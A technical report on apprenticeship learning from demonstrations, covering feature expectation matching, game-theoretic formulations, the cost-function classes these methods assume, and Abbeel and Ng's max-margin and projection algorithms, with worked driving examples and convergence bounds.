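# Apprenticeship Learning: Feature Expectation Matching, Game-Theoretic Methods and the Cost Functions They Assume

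## Learning from an expert when the cost function is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acquires a skill from recordings of an expert, without a written definition of good performance. The learner doesn't know the cost function, which assigns a number to every situation and action. The expert tries, perhaps imperfectly, to keep this cost low, and the learner must find a way of behaving that costs no more than the expert's under the same unknown function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the formulation of the problem that much later work starts from.

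Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify the weights for these factors. Even a goal that is easy to state in English, such as their suggestion of "personal happiness", is hard to write as a function of the cars' positions. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, and Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, add that behaviour is quite sensitive to the weights chosen. Demonstrating the behaviour is much less work. For each driving style in the 2004 experiments, one of the authors drove a simulator for two minutes.

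Here, "expert" means whoever sets the standard that the learner has to meet, even if the behavior is bad. One of those driving styles, for example, consisted of hitting as many cars as possible.

### The decision problem

The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1), and a cost function c(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In apprenticeship learning, the learner has access to all of these except the cost function.

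In the 2004 simulator, the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Three of its five actions steer it into a lane, and the other two take it off the road to the left or right. Because its speed never changes, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Its expected cost is

J(π, c) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

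where the average runs over the starting state, the traffic and any randomness in the policy itself. The factor γᵗ is the discounting: with γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps ahead weighs about 37 percent as much as a crash now, and the weights over the whole future add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

Much of the literature uses rewards, which an agent maximises, but *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) uses costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so results carry over between the two conventions. This report uses costs from here on, so lower values are better.

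The expected cost J(π, c) also equals the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure. ρ(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits the pair (s, a), defined as the sum over t of γᵗ times the probability of being in state s and taking action a at time t. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the traffic but not on the cost, so a learner can estimate it without knowing the expert's cost function.

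### Features and feature expectations

An arbitrary cost function has one unknown number for every state-action pair. To reduce the number of unknowns, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the cost is a weighted sum of k known functions, called features or basis costs, which a person supplies: c(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the k feature values and w the k unknown weights. Their driving simulator had 15 features. Five indicated the car's lane, counting each side of the road as a lane, and ten encoded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, with zero meaning a collision. Adding features loosens the assumption, and with a separate feature for every state-action pair, any cost function fits the form.

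The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Syed and Schapire call the name somewhat misleading, because the quantity is a cumulative, discounted total and not an average per step. Its use becomes clear on substituting the linear cost into the definition of expected cost:

J(π, c) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π).

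The second line needs only the linearity of expectation. If two policies have the same k feature expectations, they have the same expected cost for every w.

The driving style that Abbeel and Ng labelled "nice" avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. On the scale they print, its five lane entries sum to one, so they can be read as shares of driving time: about 0.60 in the right lane, 0.20 in the middle, 0.13 on the left and 0.07 off the road to the right. The collision entry is zero. In total, 15 numbers summarize two minutes of driving, or 1,200 samples, and if the cost is linear in those features, nothing else about the driving affects its cost.

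The learner does not observe the expert's true vector μ_E, so it estimates μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals over m recorded trajectories. It cuts each trajectory off where discounting has made the remainder negligible.

Nearly every algorithm involves mixed policies. A mixed policy picks an ordinary policy at random at the start of each episode, and the car follows that policy to the end. The feature expectations of a mixed policy are the average of those of the ordinary policies, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a mixed policy is equally likely to pick a policy that keeps to the right lane or one that keeps to the left, the car spends half its time in each lane on average, although it stays in one lane during any single drive. Mixing therefore lets a learner achieve any weighted average of the feature expectations it can already produce. When the cost function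 is known, mixing has no advantage, because the best mixed policy does no better than the best ordinary one, as Syed and Schapire note.

### Copying actions, recovering the cost, or matching performance

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer. It needs no model of the traffic and no cost function, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. But driving is sequential, so a small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the car soon reaches states that the expert never visited. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states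 met in use covariate shift. One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner drive and then has the expert label the states it reached, so the expert must remain available.

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given cost function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a cost function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. According to *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Stuart Russell first defined the problem formally in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the first algorithms relevant here. The appeal of this approach is that an inferred cost function can generalise to situations the expert never demonstrated. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from example routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular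 junction but has no guidance at a junction missing from the examples, whereas a robot that has inferred a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets the expert never used.

Apprenticeship learning, in the narrow sense, aims to find a policy that performs at least as well as the expert's, rather than to copy the expert's actions or recover the expert's cost. Usage varies, as Abbeel and Ng apply the term to all learning from demonstration, and textbooks tend to classify their method as inverse reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues define the narrow sense precisely by assuming that the true cost belongs to some class C of cost functions and seeking a policy π with J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in C, where π_E is the expert's policy.

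Each approach therefore has to assume a class of policies, rewards or costs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines cloning as picking a policy from a policy class and inverse reinforcement learning as picking a reward from a reward class. Apprenticeship learning starts from a class of costs but doesn't have to pick one.

### Why the expert's behaviour does not reveal the cost

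The trouble with recovering the cost is that far too many costs fit. Ng and Russell characterised all of them for a finite MDP, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an accessible account of the result. Suppose that costs depend on the state only, and relabel the actions so that the expert takes action 1 everywhere. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a, I for the identity matrix and c for the list of costs, one per state. In cost form, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

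(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ c ≤ 0 in every component.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹ c lists the expected future cost from each state if the expert's policy continues. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference between the average future cost after the expert's action and the average after action a. The condition therefore means that taking action a once and then returning to the expert's policy never lowers the expected future cost.

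Setting c to zero, or to any other constant, satisfies the inequalities whatever the expert does, because every policy is then optimal. Since the inequalities are linear, any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still introduces the problem as inherently ill-posed, using the all-zero reward as its example.

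Excluding trivial cost functions can still leave more than one that explains the expert's behaviour. If a driver never leaves the right lane, for example, the recordings don't show whether the middle lane is better than the left. One cost function may prefer the middle lane and another the left, so the two would send the car to different lanes if roadworks closed the right one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, make the general point that the rewards that explain one behaviour form a "feasible set", whose members may lead to different policies in a new environment. This is a problem because the main reason for learning the reward was to use it in new environments. Demonstrations under different dynamics can narrow the set, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*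 (2026) studies how to choose them so that few are needed.

Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose among the rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour. They preferred rewards that separate the expert's policy as sharply as possible from inferior ones, and rewards that are small and concentrated on few states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the designer rather than the data.

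Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice by asking for less. They wanted a policy whose expected cost is within ε of the expert's under the true cost, whatever that is. For this it is enough to bring μ(π) close to μ_E. If the Euclidean distance between the two vectors is at most ε, then for every weight vector w of length at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The true w is one of these, and the learner does not need to know which. The all-zero cost also causes no problem in apprenticeship learning, although in inverse reinforcement learning it is a wrong answer that meets every condition for a solution. It only adds one more cost under which the learner must do no worse than the expert, and every policy meets that requirement.

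Their algorithm produces weight vectors in order to find policies, but the guarantee does not depend on them. The driving results give good reason for caution about reading these weights as motives. In one style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into those in the way. The weights behind the learned policy include a small positive reward for collisions, 0.0094. The policy itself was close to the demonstration. It stayed in the middle lane throughout, and the collision entry in its feature expectations was 0.054, compared with the demonstrator's 0.060.

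Matching feature expectations is a weaker goal than recovering the expert's cost function, and the resulting policy may not transfer to a new environment. Feature expectations depend on the transition probabilities, so a policy that matches the expert on one road is not guaranteed to do so on another. However, the expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to do well, "without necessarily succeeding", whereas Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the expert's policy is optimal.

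Guarantees in this field bound how much the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's. Given k features, discount factor γ and m recorded trajectories, the excess is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ accounts for the chance that the m trajectories were unrepresentative.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A learner that must do well under every cost in a class is in much the same position as a player facing a hostile opponent, so tools from game theory apply. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe such a game by a table of losses. One player picks a row, trying to make the entry small, and the other picks a column, trying to make it large. In the made-up driving example below, the learner picks a policy and the opponent picks what the policy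 is penalized for.

| Learner's expected cost | Charge for near misses | Charge for lost time |
|---|---|---|
| Hang back | 1 | 4 |
| Overtake | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each player must choose a single row or column. If the learner commits first, its cost could be as high as 4 if it hangs back and 3 if it overtakes, so it overtakes and incurs a cost of 3. If the opponent commits first, the learner can reply with the lower-cost row. The opponent's best choice is then to penalize lost time, which gives the learner a cost of 2, one less than when it commits first.

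When both players can randomise, it no longer matters who commits first. The learner can keep its expected cost to 2.5 under either column by hanging back with probability 1/4, and the opponent can keep that cost from falling below 2.5 under either row by putting probability 1/2 on each column. The value of the game is therefore 2.5. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every finite zero-sum game has a value, meaning that the smallest worst-case loss the row player can secure by moving first equals the largest loss the column player can force by moving first. Ash (2014), in the Princeton lecture notes *COS 511*, remarks that this may seem counterintuitive, since the player who moves second has more information.

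The learner's probability distribution over rows is a mixed policy. The opponent's distribution over columns is a weight vector w over basis costs, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Syed and Schapire built their method on this correspondence. They subtract the expert's cost from each entry, so a negative entry means the learner has a lower cost than the expert.

The theorem matters because the learner must move first, choosing a policy without ever being told the cost. It lets us reason about the opposite order, in which the learner knows the cost and only has to find its best response, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For any known cost, the best response is an optimal policy, so it costs no more than the expert's policy. The value of the game, with the expert's cost subtracted, is therefore at most zero. This means that a single mixed policy does at least as well as the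 expert under every weighting.

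## How the assumed set of cost functions defines the objective

In the driving game above, the opponent could choose any weighting of a few basis costs. Ho and colleagues generalise this by letting the opponent choose any cost function in the assumed class C. The choice of C determines the quantity that the learner minimises, so two learners with the same demonstrations but different classes can prefer different policies.

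### The worst-case gap

For most useful classes, the requirement that J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every cost c in C is an infinite list of constraints. Ho and colleagues replace the list with a single number, the worst-case gap:

δ(π) = sup [ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ] over all c in C.

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound. For the classes in the table below, some cost always attains it, so it is a maximum. The learner must find the policy with the smallest δ(π).

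If a policy has a gap of 2, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by 2 under some cost function in the class. That function may not be the true one, so the learner could still be doing well, and we know only that its true excess cost is at most 2. With a gap of zero, the learner does no worse than the expert under any cost function in the class. With a gap of −2, the learner's cost is at least 2 lower than the expert's under every cost function in the class.

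The expert's own policy has a gap of exactly zero, so the smallest achievable gap is never positive if the learner can choose from all policies. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, call this smallest gap β* and state the resulting guarantee:

J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) + β* for the true cost c.

If an algorithm stops within ε of the minimum, the right-hand side increases by ε. The guarantee no longer applies if the true cost lies outside C.

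*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) introduces the objective in two steps: find the worst cost function for a given policy, then find the policy with the lowest expected cost under it. Carrying out these steps once, in that order, would not work, because the worst cost function changes with the policy. In the driving game above, the worst cost function for a learner that overtakes is the one that penalises near misses, which gives it a cost of 3. The best response to that cost function is to hang back, but the learner then has a cost of 4 under the function that penalises lost time, so its worst-case cost has risen. The paper's full objective avoids this by placing the maximum over cost functions inside the minimum over policies, so that each candidate policy is evaluated under its own worst cost function.

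### Why the l2 class leads to feature matching

The l2 class contains every cost c(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) whose weight vector has Euclidean length at most 1. Write g = μ(π) − μ_E for the feature gap, the difference between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's. With each supremum running over all w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1,

δ(π) = sup [ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ]

= sup [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ]

= sup w · g

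= ‖g‖₂.

The second line uses the linearity of the cost in the features, and the third collects terms. The last line needs two facts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · g ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₂, so no permitted weight vector can produce more than ‖g‖₂. And one of them does produce that much: w = g/‖g‖₂ has length 1, and its product with g is ‖g‖₂. (If g is zero, every w gives zero.)

The Cauchy–Schwarz half of this argument showed earlier that close feature expectations are sufficient. The other half shows that they are also necessary, because if the learner's feature expectations are 0.3 away from the expert's, some cost in the l2 class makes the learner exactly 0.3 worse. Ho and colleagues point out that minimising the worst-case gap over the l2 class is therefore the same problem as feature expectation matching.

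Suppose the two features are near misses and minutes lost, and g = (3, −4), so the learner has 3 more near misses than the expert and loses 4 fewer minutes. The worst weights are g/5 = (0.6, −0.8), and the gap is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. These weights penalize near misses and reward losing time. Few drivers want to lose time, but the l2 class includes cost functions that reward it, so the learner's faster driving increases the gap.

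### Other classes and the distances they induce

The same calculation works for other sets of weights. The table adds two policies to the example. One has 4.5 more near misses than the expert and loses the same amount of time, and the other has fewer near misses than the expert and loses less time.

| Class | Permitted weights | Worst-case gap | g = (3, −4) | g = (4.5, 0) | g = (−3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
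| Simplex | Non-negative, sum to 1 | Largest signed coordinate of g | 3 | 4.5 | −3 |
| l1 ball | Absolute values sum to at most 1 | Largest absolute coordinate | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| l2 ball | Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean length of g | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| l∞ ball | Each between −1 and 1 | Sum of absolute coordinates | 7 | 4.5 | 7 |

Each class contains the one above it, so the gap never shrinks down a column. For g = (3, −4), the worst weights are (1, 0) in the simplex, (0, −1) in the l1 ball and (1, −1) in the l∞ ball. The worst weights in the simplex and the l1 ball fall on a single feature, whereas those in the l∞ ball penalise every difference with a weight of magnitude 1.

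For the same demonstrations, the choice of cost class can reverse the ranking of two policies. The policy with g = (3, −4) is better than the one with g = (4.5, 0) under the simplex and the l1 ball, but worse under the l2 and l∞ balls.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for the three balls. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of w · g over all w in the original norm's unit ball. A learner that minimises its distance from the expert in some norm also minimises its worst-case excess cost relative to the expert, over all costs in the unit ball of the dual norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l∞ norms are dual to each other, which is why the formulas in their rows look swapped. The simplex is not the unit ball of any norm, and the "distance" it induces can be negative.

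These numbers depend on the units of the features. If we measure lost time in hours instead of minutes, the second coordinate of g shrinks from −4 to about −0.07, and near misses dominate in every class. Limiting the length of w therefore means little unless the features have a fixed scale. Abbeel and Ng require each feature to lie between 0 and 1, and Syed and Schapire between −1 and 1.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, use the l∞ ball, so their objective is the sum of absolute differences between feature expectations. Matching the expert over this class becomes very demanding as the number of features grows. With one indicator feature for every state-action pair, the class contains all costs with values between −1 and 1, and μ(π) is the occupancy measure. The gap is then 2/(1 − γ) times the total variation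 distance between the two occupancy measures, each rescaled to sum to 1. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event.) With γ = 0.99 the factor is 200, so a learner that spends 1 percent of its discounted time differently from the expert has a gap of 2.

Junca and Leiva use this class of all bounded costs and argue that it isn't restrictive, because any cost function can be rescaled to fit inside it. The alternative, a set of mixtures of known costs, requires identifying those costs beforehand, which they call generally nontrivial. But with the larger class, the gap reaches zero only when the learner visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this is impractical in a large environment. A finite set of demonstrations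 misses most state-action pairs, so the estimated occupancy measure is zero there, and exact matching would make the learner avoid those pairs only because data is missing.

Ho and Ermon also give a formula for the worst-case gap that holds for every class C of cost functions, linear or not. The gap is the convex conjugate of the indicator function of C, evaluated at the difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. The indicator function is zero for a cost inside C and infinity for a cost outside it. The convex conjugate of a function f at x is the supremum over y of x · y − f(y), so subtracting infinity excludes the costs outside C from the supremum. A finite penalty would discourage some costs without forbidding them.

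Adding averages of costs already in C leaves the gap unchanged, because the learner's excess under an average cost can't exceed its largest excess under the costs being averaged. The simplex class therefore has the same gap as the k basis costs, and the learner only has to check k numbers. Ho and colleagues note that no finite list can replace the l2 ball in this way.

Two richer classes lead to well-known distances between occupancy measures:

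- A kernel ball contains the functions of norm at most 1 in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a function space with an inner product. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument carries over, and the gap is the maximum mean discrepancy.
- A Lipschitz ball contains the costs that change no faster than the distance between state-action pairs. The gap is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one occupancy measure into the other by moving mass around. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* includes a neural-network method of this type, Wasserstein GAIL, among the algorithms that its framework covers.

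### Symmetric and one-sided classes

The last column of the table shows the main structural difference. The learner has 3 fewer near misses than the expert and loses 4 fewer minutes, yet its gap under the l2 class is 5. A perfect copy of the expert would count as better because its gap would be zero.

This happens because the l2 ball is symmetric, so if it contains a cost c, it also contains −c. A learner that beats the expert by 4 under c does worse by 4 under −c, so its worst-case gap is at least 4. Under a symmetric class, the worst-case gap is never below zero, and it equals zero only if the learner matches the expert's expected cost under every cost in the class. The l1, l∞, kernel and Lipschitz balls are also symmetric. Syed and Schapire raised this objection to Abbeel and Ng's method, which guarantees that the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but also keeps it from doing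 much better.

The simplex class excludes weights that reward near misses or lost time. It therefore gives the better driver a gap of −3, meaning that this driver's cost is at least 3 lower than the expert's for any weights in the class. To use this class, the designer must already know that each basis cost measures something bad. The improvement over the expert comes from that knowledge, since the demonstrations don't show whether more or less of a feature is better.

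A one-sided class doesn't always allow an improvement, though. The minimax theorem gives the exact condition:

min over π of max over w of w · g = max over w of min over π of w · g.

On the right-hand side, the learner's best response to fixed weights beats the expert by the amount the expert falls short of optimal. The outer maximum is reached at the weights where this shortfall is smallest. If the smallest shortfall is 2, the learner can achieve a gap of −2. If at least one cost in the class makes the expert optimal, the best achievable gap is zero.

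In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe both orders of optimization for any convex set of weights, such as the simplex or the l2 ball. They call the search for the policy apprenticeship learning and the search for the weights inverse reinforcement learning. Over the l2 ball, the search for the weights has a trivial solution, w = 0, which is again the all-zero cost.

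The condition also matters when choosing features. Exactly one of the five lane features in Abbeel and Ng's simulator is active at any moment, so a cost that puts weight 1/5 on each is constant, and every policy is optimal under it. If these were the only features, the simplex class could not produce a negative gap either, because any reduction in the time the learner spends in one lane adds time in another. Some coordinate of g is therefore positive unless all of them are zero. Using one indicator per state-action pair has the same effect.

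To make their one-sided class symmetric, Syed and Schapire add the negative of every feature and one feature that is always zero. The gap (3, −4) becomes (3, −4, −3, 4, 0), whose largest coordinate is 4, the value for the l1 ball. They observe that this forces the value of the game to zero, so their method mimics the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's does. They advise including both a feature and its negative when the designer is unsure whether the feature is good or bad.

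Following that advice can hide improvements over the expert. A single such pair raises the best achievable gap to zero, because half the weight on a feature and half on its negative cancel to the all-zero cost. Suppose the designer knows near misses are bad but includes both signs of "drives in the middle lane". A policy with 3 fewer near misses than the expert and the same use of the middle lane then has coordinates (−3, 0, 0) and a gap of zero. This policy is optimal under the objective, but so is a copy of the expert.

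Later accounts sometimes overlook this distinction. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* describes Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), as minimising the largest absolute difference from the expert, which is the objective for the l1 ball. The original algorithm minimises the largest signed difference. For the driver who is better than the expert on both counts, the largest absolute difference is 4 and the largest signed difference is −3.

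### Assuming an l1 ball and searching an l2 ball

For their guarantee, Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the cost of each step between −1 and 1 when the features are between 0 and 1. Their algorithm instead searches the l2 ball, the set of all weight vectors of Euclidean length at most 1. The guarantee still holds because ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ for every vector, so the l2 ball contains every weight vector they assumed possible.

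It also contains many that they had ruled out. With 15 features, a vector with every weight equal to 1/√15, about 0.26, has Euclidean length 1, but its weights sum to about 3.9. The learner has to guard against this cost as well. For k features,

max |gᵢ| ≤ ‖g‖₂ ≤ √k max |gᵢ|,

where the left-hand side is the gap for the class they assumed and the middle is the gap they minimise. If each of 15 coordinates is off by 0.1, the first is 0.1 and the second about 0.39. A learner that aims for a Euclidean distance of 0.1 may therefore have to match each feature almost four times as closely as the assumption requires. The same factor appears in their proof about sampling error. To keep the Euclidean error in μ_E below ε/2, they ask for an error of at most ε/(2√k) in every coordinate, and this raises the number of demonstrations that the proof calls for.

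The l2 ball also makes the search for weights harder. Ng and Russell could solve a similar step as a linear program, but the Euclidean constraint makes this one a quadratic program.

In return, the guarantee covers every true cost in the l2 ball, which is a larger set than Abbeel and Ng assumed. The l2 ball is also geometrically more convenient. Exactly one of the feature expectations that mixed policies can achieve is closest to μ_E in Euclidean distance, and the worst weights point along the line between the two. In the l1 ball, the worst weights can be concentrated on one feature and shift to another after a small change in the policy. Euclidean distance also allows orthogonal projection, which Abbeel and Ng use in a second version of their algorithm to find weights without a quadratic program.

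## Feature expectation matching: the two algorithms of Abbeel and Ng

Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for matching the expert's feature expectations without listing those of every policy. A full list would make matching a simple geometry problem, but it would be far too long. An MDP with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same state), so a grid of 100 squares with four moves has about 10^60. Both algorithms build a short list. Each round solves one ordinary reinforcement learning problem and adds the resulting policy, until some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations close to the expert's.

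### The max-margin algorithm

In cost form, the first algorithm runs as follows.

1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations. Pick any policy π₀ and compute μ(π₀), by simulation if necessary.
2. Find the weight vector w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that gives the largest t for which w · μ(πⱼ) ≥ w · μ_E + t holds for every policy πⱼ on the list.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Solve the MDP with cost w · φ(s, a) to get an optimal policy πᵢ.
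5. Compute μ(πᵢ), add πᵢ to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 searches for a cost function under which every listed policy costs at least t more than the expert's, where t is the margin in the algorithm's name. Step 4 then finds a policy that does at least as well as the expert's under that cost function, so the next round has to search for a different one.

The quadratic program in step 2 also trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here μ_E is the only point labeled 1, and the feature expectations of the listed policies are labeled −1. The vector w is perpendicular to the separating plane. The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest feature expectations of any mixture of the listed policies, so the algorithm stops when some mixture's feature expectations are within ε of μ_E.

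### The projection algorithm

The second algorithm needs no quadratic program, because it keeps track of a single mixture. Let m be the feature expectations of that mixture, with m = μ(π₀) at the start. Each round sets w = m − μ_E, solves the MDP with cost w · φ(s, a), and writes p for the feature expectations of the optimal policy. It then moves m to the point nearest μ_E on the line through m and p:

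m ← m + α(p − m), where α = (p − m) · (μ_E − m) / ‖p − m‖².

The algorithm stops when ‖m − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The weights w are the feature gap of the current mixture. Near misses get a positive cost in the next round if the mixture has more of them than the expert, and a negative cost if it has fewer. The length of w doesn't matter, since rescaling a cost leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The new mixture plays the new policy with probability α, the step size, and the probabilities of all earlier policies are multiplied by 1 − α.

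### An example with three policies

A small example has two features, near misses and minutes lost, and three deterministic policies with feature expectations A = (1, 4), B = (4, 1) and C = (5, 5). The expert's feature expectations are (4, 3). By mixing these policies, the learner can reach any point in the triangle ABC, which contains the expert's point. The projection algorithm starts from C, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 from the expert's point. The table scales the weights to whole numbers.

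| Round | Weights w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Best response | α | New point m | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 9 | 6 | 15 | B | 9/17 | (4.47, 2.88) | 0.49 |
| 2 | (4, −1) | 0 | 15 | 15 | A | 15/113 | (4.01, 3.03) | 0.03 |

In round 1, C is worse than the expert on both features, so both features get a positive cost and B has the lowest cost of any policy. The mixture of B and C then loses slightly less time than the expert, so the cost function in round 2 rewards lost time and A becomes the best response.

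The mixture now plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 13.3, 45.9 and 40.8 percent. An exact match requires probabilities a, b and c that sum to 1 and satisfy

a + 4b + 5c = 4 and 4a + b + 5c = 3.

The only solution is a = 2/15, b = 7/15 and c = 6/15, so the matching policy plays C in 40 percent of episodes, even though C is worse than the expert on both features. The two features add up to 5 for A and for B, 7 for the expert and 10 for C, so matching the expert's total requires giving C a weight of 2/5.

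B has as many near misses as the expert and loses 2 fewer minutes. Anyone who dislikes both near misses and lost time would choose B, but a learner that uses the l2 class must also allow for cost functions that reward lost time.

On this problem the max-margin algorithm takes the same first two steps. Once A is on the list, the triangle contains the expert's point, so the margin is zero and the algorithm can compute the exact probabilities. The projection algorithm can't, because round 1 fixed the ratio of B to C at 9 to 8 and an exact match needs 7 to 6. It has to use B and A again, which reduces the distance to 0.010 and then 0.003.

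### What the learner ends up with

When the max-margin algorithm stops, it returns the whole list of policies. For every weight vector w of length at most 1, at least one listed policy costs no more than the expert's cost plus ε. Which policy that is depends on w, which the learner doesn't know. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person test the policies and pick an acceptable one. In the example, a person who picks B supplies the missing information that lost time is bad.

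If no person is available to choose among the policies, the learner can solve one more quadratic program to find the mixture of them whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E. The guarantee then holds for this single mixed policy under every w.

Neither option needs the full list of policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. Three policies are therefore enough for two features, as in the exact match above, and 16 are enough for the driving simulator's 15 features. The mixture's cost is a weighted average of its members' costs, so at least one member's cost is no higher than the mixture's. A person therefore has to test only the policies in this smaller mixture.

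Playing C for whole episodes may be unacceptable even if the average is right. A theorem of Syed, Bowling and Schapire, which Zahavy and colleagues restate in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, shows how to convert any mixed policy into a single policy that randomises at each step and has the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the mixture's discounted visits to the state. This spreads the bad driving over every episode without reducing the total.

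All of this assumes that the true cost is linear in the features. If it also has a part that the features can't express, the learner's excess cost grows in proportion to the largest value of that part. The constant can be large. With γ = 0.99, an unexplained cost of up to 0.01 per step can change each policy's total by 1, and so change the difference between the learner's total and the expert's by 2.

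### How many rounds the algorithms need

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 bounds the number of rounds for both algorithms by

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ) ε) ) ).

The number of states doesn't appear, although it does affect how long each round takes.

The proof establishes the minimum amount by which a single round reduces d, the distance from m to μ_E. Let D be an upper bound on the distance between any two achievable points. With features between 0 and 1, each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so we can take D = √k/(1 − γ).

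The best response costs no more than the expert under w = m − μ_E. Geometrically, this means that p lies at least as far from m as μ_E does, measured in the direction of μ_E. Sideways it can be off by at most D. In the worst case, p is level with the expert and a full D to one side, and the line from m to p then passes μ_E at a distance of

d · D / √(D² + d²).

This is the largest distance that can remain after the round. While d is at least ε, each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most D/√(D² + ε²), and the theorem follows by counting rounds. (The published lemma has k where the rest of the proof has √k. The version in Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, has √k.)

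The logarithm comes from treating every round as if it were as slow as the last. If we keep d in the bound, square it and invert it, we get

1/d_new² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D².

So 1/d² grows by at least 1/D² per round, and after n rounds the distance is at most D/√n. Reaching ε takes at most D²/ε² = k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, and this bound has no logarithmic factor. Zahavy and colleagues got the same improvement from known results in convex optimisation.

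These bounds are very loose. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiment has k = 64 and γ = 0.99, so D = 800. For ε = 1, or 0.01 if we rescale the feature expectations to shares of time, the bound in the original proof is about 8.6 million rounds, and the bound without the logarithm is 640,000. Their convergence plot ends at 30 rounds. The bounds are loose partly because exactly one of the 64 features is active at any time. The feature expectations of two policies can therefore be at most about 141 apart, and using 141 instead of 800 lowers the bound of 640,000 rounds to 20,000.

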